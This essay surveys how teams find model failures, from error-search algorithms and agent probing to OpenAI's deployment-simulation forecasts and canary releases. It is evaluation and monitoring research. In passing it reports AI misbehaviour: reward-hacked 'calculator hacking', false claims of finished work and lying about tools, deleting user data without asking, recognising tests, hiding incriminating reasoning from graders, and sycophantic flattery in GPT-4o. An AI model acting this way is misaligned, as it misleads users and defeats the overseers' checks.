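The bandit algorithm earns the same utility for every confident error of equal cost. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that this rewards finding the same kind of error repeatedly. A tenth white dog counts as much as the first brown one, a tight cluster of errors counts as much as a spread that shows how far a blind spot extends, and an error on a rare input counts as much as one on a common input. When they ran the best possible bandit strategy on pictures of cats and dogs, the first errors it found were mostly tabby cats near a cage. The researchers had left black cats out of the training data, so the errors on tabbies may have been a failure they had not planted.

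Their alternative rewards a search for how much of the data its finds help to explain:

*U* = Σ_x *c*_x · max_q sim(*x*, *q*).

The sum runs over all inputs *x* in the pool, *c*_x is the model's confidence on *x*, and sim(*x*, *q*) is the similarity between *x* and a confident error *q* that the search has found. For each *x*, only the most similar *q* counts. Suppose a white poodle has a similarity of 0.90 to the first white dog found. A second white dog might raise the poodle's highest similarity to 0.92, which adds almost nothing to the sum, while the first brown dog could raise a brown spaniel's highest similarity from 0.10 to 0.90.

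Finding the best set of queries under this measure is computationally intractable, so Bansal and Weld use a greedy algorithm that always picks the item with the largest expected gain. They compared it with the bandit method and with an upper bound, the score of a greedy search that is given the locations of all the errors.

| Task | Missing from training | Gain over the bandit | Share of the upper bound |
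|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film opinions | A subgroup of mostly negative sentences | 43% | 59% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | A subgroup of mostly subjective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Amazon reviews | Books | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | Black cats | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld acknowledge that the gains arise partly because they scored the bandit algorithm on a different goal from the one it pursues. The last column is more informative, showing that the greedy search reached, on average, 61% of what would have been possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

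In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) question whether confident errors are the right thing to search for. If a model is calibrated, 35% of its answers at 65% confidence should be wrong. A search with a confidence threshold of 0.65 can therefore collect many of these "unknown unknowns" and show only that the model is calibrated. A team still has to plan for such errors, but it learns nothing new about the model by finding more of them.

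Maurer and Bennette also found that coverage can reward the wrong search. The formula gives credit for errors near confident predictions, even if the errors are barely above the threshold. In their tests, checking the least certain items achieved higher coverage than Bansal and Weld's algorithm on all four tasks, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had reported. Maurer and Bennette ran the comparison on 1,000 random samples per task, so their result is unlikely to be luck, but their samples were smaller than the original test sets, which may explain part of the conflict.

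Maurer and Bennette propose the measure

*W* = Σ_q ln(1/(1 − *c*_q)) − (1/*n*) Σ_x min_q *d*(*x*, *q*).

This measure needs no threshold. The first sum covers the errors found and gives more weight to confident ones, about 1.05 for an error at 65% confidence and 4.6 for one at 99%. The second part subtracts the average distance *d* from each of the *n* inputs to the nearest error found, so a search scores higher if the errors it finds are spread out.

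To compare searches that pursue different goals, they divide the number of errors found by the number that the model's confidence predicts:

errors found / Σ(1 − *c*_x), summed over the items checked.

A search that checks 100 items the model labeled with 90% confidence should find 10 errors. If it finds 25, the ratio is 2.5, and the model is overconfident on those items. On the cat and dog pictures, the typical ratio for their algorithm was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. It also did best on the Amazon reviews. On the two sets of short texts, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well.

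This ratio is more useful to a team than a plain count, because a group of inputs with far more errors than expected is a good candidate for a failure mode. The objection also barely weakens the most striking result from Beat the Machine. A calibrated model should never be wrong at 100% confidence, so every severe error the workers found was evidence of overconfidence.

### Language models that search for failures

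All these methods need people to write, find or label the test cases. A language model can do much of that work and can write new inputs instead of choosing them from a fixed pool.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to find factual errors. Its system, SEA, tests a model with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o writes from Wikipedia paragraphs. It begins with 40 random paragraphs and notes those on which the model gets more than half the questions wrong. It then retrieves similar paragraphs, tests the model on 40 of them, and repeats until the budget runs out. If a paragraph mostly leads to others that the model handles well, SEA stops searching near it. Like the bandit method, SEA relies on errors clustering, and it similarly favors errors like those it has already found.

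Eight models had an average error rate of 38% on questions generated by SEA, against 30% on an equal number from an earlier system, AutoBencher. Song and colleagues report that SEA cost a ninth as much per error as AutoBencher. They also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as a second system, Automated Capability Discovery, at 1/599 of the cost per error. The units in that second comparison differ, however, because it counts failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and paragraphs with a high error rate for SEA.

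To look for false findings, five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the source paragraphs and found every answer correct. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of SEA's questions would fail that check. The check would not catch mistakes in Wikipedia. SEA also does not record the tested model's confidence, so the errors it finds include some that a low confidence score might have flagged.

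*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of searches to keep finding the same failures. It alternates between generating questions on topics far from those already covered and generating variations on a particular question. To decide where to search next, it adds a bonus for little-explored branches to the failure rate seen so far, much as the bandit algorithm does. It then groups the failures and compares some of them with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly, which helps show where a failure mode ends.

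ProbeLLM used questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style test, to produce questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong 38% of the time and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got wrong 86% of the time. Its search favoured questions that the models were likely to get wrong, so these rates are poor estimates of how often either model fails in ordinary use.

Language models pose a difficulty that the image classifiers did not. They usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can handle a prompt well several times and then fail. A prompt with a 2% chance of failure will pass five attempts in a row about 90% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) treats this as another budget problem, with a limited number of attempts to divide among prompts. Its method uses early results and features of the prompts to rank those that have not yet failed, then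 uses most of the remaining attempts on the highest-ranked ones. On AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests, this concentrated the search on prompts where failures later appeared. Results from a second set, where failures were sparse, suggested the same.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on current systems. It extended the approach to agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, for instance by running programs and editing files, managed by surrounding software (a "harness"). The study covered 22 combinations of model and harness, with models including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and versions of GPT-5.6. It started from 14 benchmark tasks that the agent under test had failed at least once.

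GPT-5.6 Sol builds new tests from each task. Each test has a working environment, an instruction, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. If the agent fails, GPT-5.6 Sol reads the record of the run and proposes a cause. For example, if an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report, the proposed cause might be that the agent treats the calculation as the end of the job.

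ProbeAgent then tests this explanation on "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected trigger but change the setting. A sibling task might require figures from a database and a report in another file format. If there are at least three siblings and the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, the system classes it as a behavior of the agent instead of a difficulty with one task.

The search collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. In one failure mode, an agent hands a customer over to a human but skips the closing steps the task requires. In another, an agent keeps planning a necessary action but never takes it before the run ends. A fixed list of categories would have hidden such differences. In a subset of 961 failures, the category "incomplete work" held 264, which ProbeAgent spread over 163 groups.

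However, the number of failure modes depends heavily on how finely the system divides the failures. The same 961 failures formed 505 groups under one setting, but 23 when the researchers removed a rule that stops loosely related failures from merging. One of those 23 groups held 650 failures. In the full collection, groups averaged about two failures each, so many descriptions are based on one or two cases.

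The sibling tests show how unreliable an explanation from a single failure can be. Of 239 proposed explanations, the search tested 119. The results were:

| Result in sibling tasks | Explanations | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 | 40.3% |
| It recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 | 21.8% |
| It recurred in at least two thirds | 20 | 16.8% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21.0% |

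Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half never recurred and about a fifth met the standard for a behavior of the agent. An error that did not recur could still be a real finding. The agent may have failed for a reason specific to the first task, or it may have a tendency that shows only occasionally. An agent that makes a mistake in 20% of runs has a 13% chance of avoiding it in nine runs (three attempts at each of three siblings).

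Faulty tests were a larger source of false findings. In 1,451 rounds of test building, 349 candidates failed a basic check, which required that the reference solution pass the test and that doing nothing fail it. A second session of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could read the tests but not change them, rejected another 638. Together the two checks rejected 68% of the rounds. The most common fault, in 565 rounds, was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. In 323 rounds, the checking program did not measure what the instruction asked for. Without the second check, many of these tests would have produced false failures and false passes.

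People checked only a small part of the output. Two annotators judged 30 failures, each with its assigned description and a similar one from another group. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the alternatives. A larger automatic check found 88.5% agreement, but GPT-5.6 Sol both assigned the descriptions and judged the assignments. A kind of mistake that this model misses could therefore go undetected at every stage, from writing the tests to explaining the failures.

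Huang and colleagues report computing use in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In a separate comparison on fixed tasks, the average run used between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens, depending on the agent. Confirming an explanation requires at least three new environments, each of which the system has to build, check and run several times. Half of the proposed explanations had not reached this stage when the search budget ran out.

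## Testing on real inputs without acting on the results

Searches for errors favour inputs that are likely to fail, so a team needs inputs from real users to estimate how often users will meet a failure. Before release, it can run a new model on those inputs and keep the outputs away from anyone who might act on them.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the old model stays in use while software sends a copy of each live input to the new one. The new model's outputs go into a log, and nobody acts on them. The team then compares them with the old model's outputs, or with what later turned out to be true.

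Suppose the hospital in the earlier example wants to replace its X-ray model. For two weeks, both models process each day's 300 films, but only the old model's answers affect the queue. If the models disagree on 3% of films, a radiologist has nine films a day to check. This comparison misses films that both models get wrong in the same way, and there may be many of these if the models learned from similar data. Comparing the models' answers with the radiologists' final reports would catch those errors too, but the team has to wait for the reports.

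Shadow running is good at revealing mismatches between the test setup and the live pipeline, the software that prepares each input for the model. Test films come from an archive, while live films pass through the hospital's imaging software first. If that software trims the upper edge of the films, the new model will miss more collapsed lungs, and the misses will appear in the log before any patient depends on the model. Live films also include some that nobody thought to put in the test set, such as those from the children's clinic.

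*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), named after the medical term for shadow running, describes a model that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. In development, it ranked an obstructed case above an unobstructed one in 90% of comparisons. When the team ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions, the figure fell to 50%, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected for these changes, the model scored between 85% and 91% on two further groups of patients.

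Because nobody sees the new model's outputs, a shadow run cannot show how people would react to them. For example, radiologists who come to trust the new model might take less care with films it does not flag. Later outcomes also reflect the old model's decisions. If the old model admits a patient, the hospital never learns how that patient would have fared at home, as with the asthmatics in the pneumonia records.

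A shadow run takes as long as the inputs take to arrive. Replay, which runs stored inputs through the new model, can cover months of use in a day, and a team can repeat it for every candidate model. However, the databases and websites that the system originally used may have changed.

### Replaying conversations with a chatbot

Replay is harder for a chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the last reply. If a new model answers the first message differently, the stored second message may no longer make sense. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, avoids this problem by replacing only one reply in each conversation.

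In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model already in use. They remove everything after each message and have the new model reply to it. If a user asked for a recipe, received one and then asked for metric quantities, the new model sees all three messages and answers the last.

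An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the team's list. For each kind on the list, a language model with fixed instructions grades the replies, and the share it marks as bad becomes the forecast rate. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four models that reason at length before answering, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, 11 concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned conduct, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let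 OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the measured rates may not hold there.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the true rate by the smaller. If a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5, which means half of the forecasts were at least that close to the true rate.

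Six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 show how much the error varied. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
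| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a team deciding whether to release a model.

A team may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) where the rate of a harmful-content category changed at least 1.5-fold. Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test built from real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the test's six errors were on extremism, where every model's failure rate on the test was zero, so it predicted no change.

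Those 13 cases come from three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers made forecasts without knowing the outcome. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts was right in 16.

The simulation compared less favorably with the simple assumption that each failure would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It was closer in 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But selecting those categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be off by at least 1.5-fold in each of them. Before release, a team also does not know which categories will change that much.

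The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better. Correcting them weakened the evidence that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts on harmful content, from *p* = 0.006 to *p* = 0.047. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

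To find out what caused the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the source of the conversations now matched real use, so any large gap between the replay rate and the real-use rate had to come from the replay setup. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

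The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software that runs the live service. They have since fixed the mismatch. A shadow run on the live service would have avoided it.

The remaining error came from differences between the old conversations and the new ones. Failure rates often varied more during the weeks one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of the variation. Because of this variation, Williams and colleagues think the most recent conversations would give better forecasts than the longer period they sampled.

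### Finding a failure that was not on the list

A team needs a category and a grader to forecast a failure. It has neither for an unknown unknown, so it depends on the audit. The only new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in this ChatGPT traffic is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to get rewarded in training without doing what its designers wanted.

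In a retrospective test, the audit found calculator hacking in replies that GPT-5.1 generated to older conversations. The researchers conclude that the audit would have found the failure before release, although OpenAI writes at one point that the method "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". The test was fairly easy, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit is sensitive.

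Calculator hacking also shows that a team can find a failure and still misjudge how common it will be. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies, which would have made the problem seem nearly solved, but the rate rose to 35.2.

After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They had calculated in advance how common such a behaviour could be without being detected, assuming they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new behaviours that common, the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%. Finding none is therefore evidence against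 any new misaligned behaviour with a rate above about 0.003%.

As with the rule of three, the limit is looser if the audit misses some cases. Except for calculator hacking, the study doesn't test how much the audit misses.

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a behaviour never appears in a replay of 200,000 messages, the rule of three rules out only rates above about one in 67,000, with 95% confidence.

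Larger samples help, but slowly. A replay of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would occur about ten times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then adjusting the failure rates to account for the biased sample. This would not help with any new abilities that users of the old model had no reason to try, because the stored conversations would contain no such requests.

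### Whether the model recognises a replay

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them and then fail in use. Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and six groups of ordinary tests, all with GPT-5.2.

For the first of three measures, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and classified it as a test or not. For the other two, monitoring software searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and for any mention of how it would be overseen or graded.

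| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model judged it to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| The reasoning considered oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests were often easy to spot because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations contain few such cues because real users wrote the messages. A model may still recognise a replay without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the last two measures would not count those cases.

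On those two measures, rates were lower in the replays than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors explain the difference. When a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, a model may start to treat the situation as possibly fake. Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool errors often lead to misaligned behaviour, so if replays produce fewer of these surprises, their forecasts may also be too low for some failures.

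### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model run those commands on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model invent the result of each command.

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The simulating model could look up what had happened in the original session and what tools had returned in other sessions. It could also safely run commands on a copy of the code from the time of the original session, and it had read-only access to network services.

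To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, the judge, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, where a perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. They had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, so a new judge might pick the real one more often.

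OpenAI's system card (safety report) for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provides some further evidence. It describes the same kind of simulation, and a judge mistook the simulated continuations for real ones 42% of the time. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model.

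According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. A team can test a forecast only if it keeps the measuring method fixed until the results are in.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the graders judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from failures that the graders no longer see. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because OpenAI's other tests, several of which measured actions directly, also found Astra better behaved.

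### Public conversations and evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI designed the method, ran the tests and supplied both the models and the graders. Outsiders cannot repeat the study in full because the conversations are private. The researchers therefore tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. With that sample size, a failure needed a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

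The average error with WildChat was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The replays also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. The conversations were older than the model, but the users' requests were enough to trigger the failure.

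Individual forecasts were much less reliable than the average suggests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with tools and longer tasks, probably because WildChat contains little of either. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

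Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned conduct from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for one category, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges may share a bias.

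Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the central comparison between forecast rates and later rates in use. The closest independent work, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), tests the narrower claim that real conversations make a test harder to recognise. Lim and Neo took 100 coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one off partway through. A language model then played the user and supplied the tool results for up to three more exchanges, steering the agent towards a particular temptation. In one scenario, the agent's password fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file.

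A judge compared the continued sessions with other real ones and picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time. The judge picked the original, unaltered sessions 43% of the time and scenarios a model invented from scratch 29% of the time. The comparison used only ten of the original sessions. Across all 900 tests, no agent stated outright that it was in a test, but five expressed a suspicion.

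These results support the idea that starting a test with real inputs keeps it realistic, even when a model writes what follows. They don't show whether OpenAI's forecasts were accurate, because Lim and Neo deliberately led the agents towards failures they had already listed and had no failure rates from real use for comparison.

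## Releasing a system in stages

Replay and shadow running don't show how people respond to a new model, so a team eventually has to let some people use it. In a staged release, the team starts with a small group and widens access in steps, checking the results before each one. It also makes sure it can switch back to the old version.

### From staff to everyone

Suppose a company runs an online assistant that answers a million questions a day, and wants to replace the model behind it. Its release plan, with invented details, might look like this:

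| Stage | What the team measures | Who decides | What triggers a halt | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, one week | Crashes, written comments | Product lead | One seriously harmful answer, or several reports of the same fault | Switch staff to the old model |
| 1% of users, three days | Crashes, slow answers and error reports, compared with other users | Release manager; any engineer on duty can halt | Crash rate well above that of the old model | Software sends the 1% back to the old model |
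| 10%, then 50%, a week each | The same, plus ratings, complaints and checked samples of answers | A panel that includes safety staff | A clear worsening on any listed measure | The same, plus restoring old settings and data |
| Everyone | The same, without a comparison group | Engineer on duty | A sharp change from recent weeks | Restart the old model, which the team has kept |

The 1% stage is a canary release, named after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as deploying a change partially and for a limited time, then evaluating it. Users outside the canary stay on the old version and serve as the control group. An A/B test also compares two versions on live users, but usually for a different purpose. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes canary releases as comparing quality, speed and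 cost, and A/B tests as measuring effects on the business.

The team has to measure the old and new versions separately. In one of Google's examples, a faulty new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The failure rate across the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which might look like ordinary variation. Measured separately, the failure rate is 20% for the new version and almost zero for the old one.

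The groups also need to run at the same time. If a team switches everyone to a new version on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, the difference may come from how people use the system on weekends. The comparison is harder still when the team has retrained a model in response to a distribution shift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the inputs may keep changing during the comparison, and that the same shift may have corrupted the new model.

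A small first stage can reveal only large problems. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a fivefold increase in crashes as an example of what a canary can detect, and leaves subtler comparisons to the 10% and later stages. Google advises choosing perhaps a dozen measures at most, because someone has to set and maintain a limit for each. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, so engineers learn to ignore the canary, and limits that are too loose let bad versions pass. For applications built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and watching for 24 to 48 hours.

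Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. A crash in a navigation app is easy to notice, but a model can return a wrong answer as quickly as a right one and without any error message. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) warns that automatic rollback needs a meaningful signal of quality, which teams often lack for a deployed model.

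### Halting and going back

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that every canary needs an explicit stop condition and someone explicitly authorized to stop it. It also recommends freezing the new version during the trial. If the model keeps learning, the version users get is no longer the one that passed the earlier tests.

If the old version is still running, a team may only need to redirect traffic to it. But a new model often comes with new software for preparing its inputs. If the hospital restored its old X-ray model but kept the new image processing, the old model would receive images unlike those it was trained on. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore recommends recording everything a model depends on and rolling it all back together.

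Rollback also cannot undo what the model has already done. An assistant that only summarises documents leaves little to repair, but one that sends emails or deletes files may cause damage that remains after the rollback. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends preparing actions in advance to compensate for such effects.

A cautious release also makes most users wait for improvements. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) proposes setting a budget for harm and choosing the size of each stage so that the chance of exhausting the budget stays small. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) similarly uses the results so far to calculate the largest next group that keeps risk within a limit. Both methods work only on harm that the team is measuring. If a failure doesn't affect those measurements, the algorithm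 will widen the release as fast as it would for a harmless update.

### Why repeated looks need a different test

Two groups of users will differ by chance even if both have the same model. A standard statistical test raises an alarm when chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies when the team checks the data once, after a number of uses it fixed beforehand.

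A team running a canary wants to check the results much more often, to stop a bad release early. Each check is another opportunity for a large difference to appear by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. This probability rises by less than five points per check because successive checks share much of their data.

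Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated repeated testing at the video service Netflix. They generated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 comparisons. The researchers' sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing, raised none.

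One simple way to build such a test is to divide the 5% among the looks. The *k*th look receives

α_k = 0.05 · 6/(π²*k*²).

The first look is allowed a 3% chance of a false alarm, and each later look is allowed that chance divided by the square of its number, which gives 0.76% for the second and 0.03% for the tenth. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the total never exceeds 5%, however often the team looks.

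Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient method, but it still needs stronger evidence than a test that checks the data only once. Suppose a team has timed 10,000 answers and wants to estimate what fraction arrive within one second, two seconds, and so on. By the formulas in their paper, the 95% margin of error is 1.4 percentage points if the team looks once, and 2.8 points if the margin has to hold at every look. To get the same precision while checking continuously, the team needs about four times as much data.

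Releasing a system in stages lets teams find large failures early. In one Netflix canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the sequential test detected it after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say the company's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The test is this fast only when events are frequent, and they note that it takes longer to produce a result for rarely used devices.

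Their test also compares whole distributions, because averages can hide harm. If a new version starts videos slightly faster for most people but much more slowly for people with poor connections, the average delay may stay the same.

A team that does not need to watch continuously can plan a limited number of looks at the results. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) applied such a plan to about 2,000 experiments at Meta, with daily looks from the fifth day. The plan cut the average length of an experiment from 14 days to about 8. It also includes a rule for stopping when a change is unlikely to succeed. If the people in charge ignore this rule and continue, the change gets extra chances to pass by luck, and the guarantee about false positives no longer holds. Perini and colleagues suggest having software enforce the stopping rule.

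### Exposure and recognition

Statistical tests can use only the failures that someone or something records. When the online assistant with a million uses a day is at the 1% stage, the new model receives 10,000 of those uses. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses then has a 95% chance of appearing within three days, but the tests cannot count it unless it is recorded.

If people recognise only one occurrence in 20, because the wrong answers are plausible and most users believe them, the team has to wait 20 times as long, or 60 days.

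With *N* uses a day, a share *s* of them going to the new model, a failure rate *p* and a recognised fraction *r*, the time needed is

days ≈ 3/(*N s p r*).

Doubling the share of users or the fraction recognised halves the wait. But the number of failures that users experience during the wait is

*N s p* × days ≈ 3/*r*,

which does not depend on *s*. With one failure in 20 recognised, about 60 failures occur whether the team waits 60 days at 1% or six days at 10%. If the team raises recognition to one in two and stays at 1%, it also waits six days, but only six failures occur. Widening the release saves time without reducing the harm, whereas better recognition does both.

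Improving recognition is hard, however. If reviewers check a random 500 of the 10,000 daily answers and catch every failure in that sample, they recognise one failure in 20 overall. To recognise half, they would have to check 5,000 answers a day. A team may do better by asking users later whether the answer was right, or by checking the kinds of answer in which earlier searches found errors.

The calculation also assumes that a single sighting is enough. If the old model sometimes fails in the same way, the team has to compare failure rates. Suppose the failure occurs once in 10,000 uses with the old model and twice in 10,000 with the new one. The team needs about 235,000 uses in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a single standard test. At 1% of traffic per group, that takes 24 days if people recognise every failure, and more than a year if they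 recognise one in 20.

### Why early users can mislead

These calculations treat early uses as a random sample of later ones. Staff are a poor sample because they know what the system is for and often know how to phrase a request so that it works. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic and patient than most people. If nobody in either group asks the assistant about medicines, a failure that affects only those questions cannot appear until a later stage.

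Choosing 1% of users at random removes this bias, but some failures take time to appear. An assistant that gradually makes people dependent on it will look harmless in a 48-hour trial, however many people take part.

Other failures appear only when someone uses the same model repeatedly. If the software chooses a version separately for each request, someone who sends 100 requests will get about one answer from the new model, and nobody will have a long conversation with it. The team can fix this by assigning each user to one version for the whole trial. This also prevents a problem that Google describes, in which an answer from the canary changes the user's next request and that request goes to the control.

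Failures that involve several users are harder to catch. For example, two people's scheduling assistants might keep moving the same meeting, each undoing the other's change, but only when both use the new model. In a random 1% release, both people will have the new model in only about one pair in 10,000, while after full release every pair will have it. Heavy traffic can also expose faults, such as slow responses, that a canary at a quiet hour would miss.

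### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

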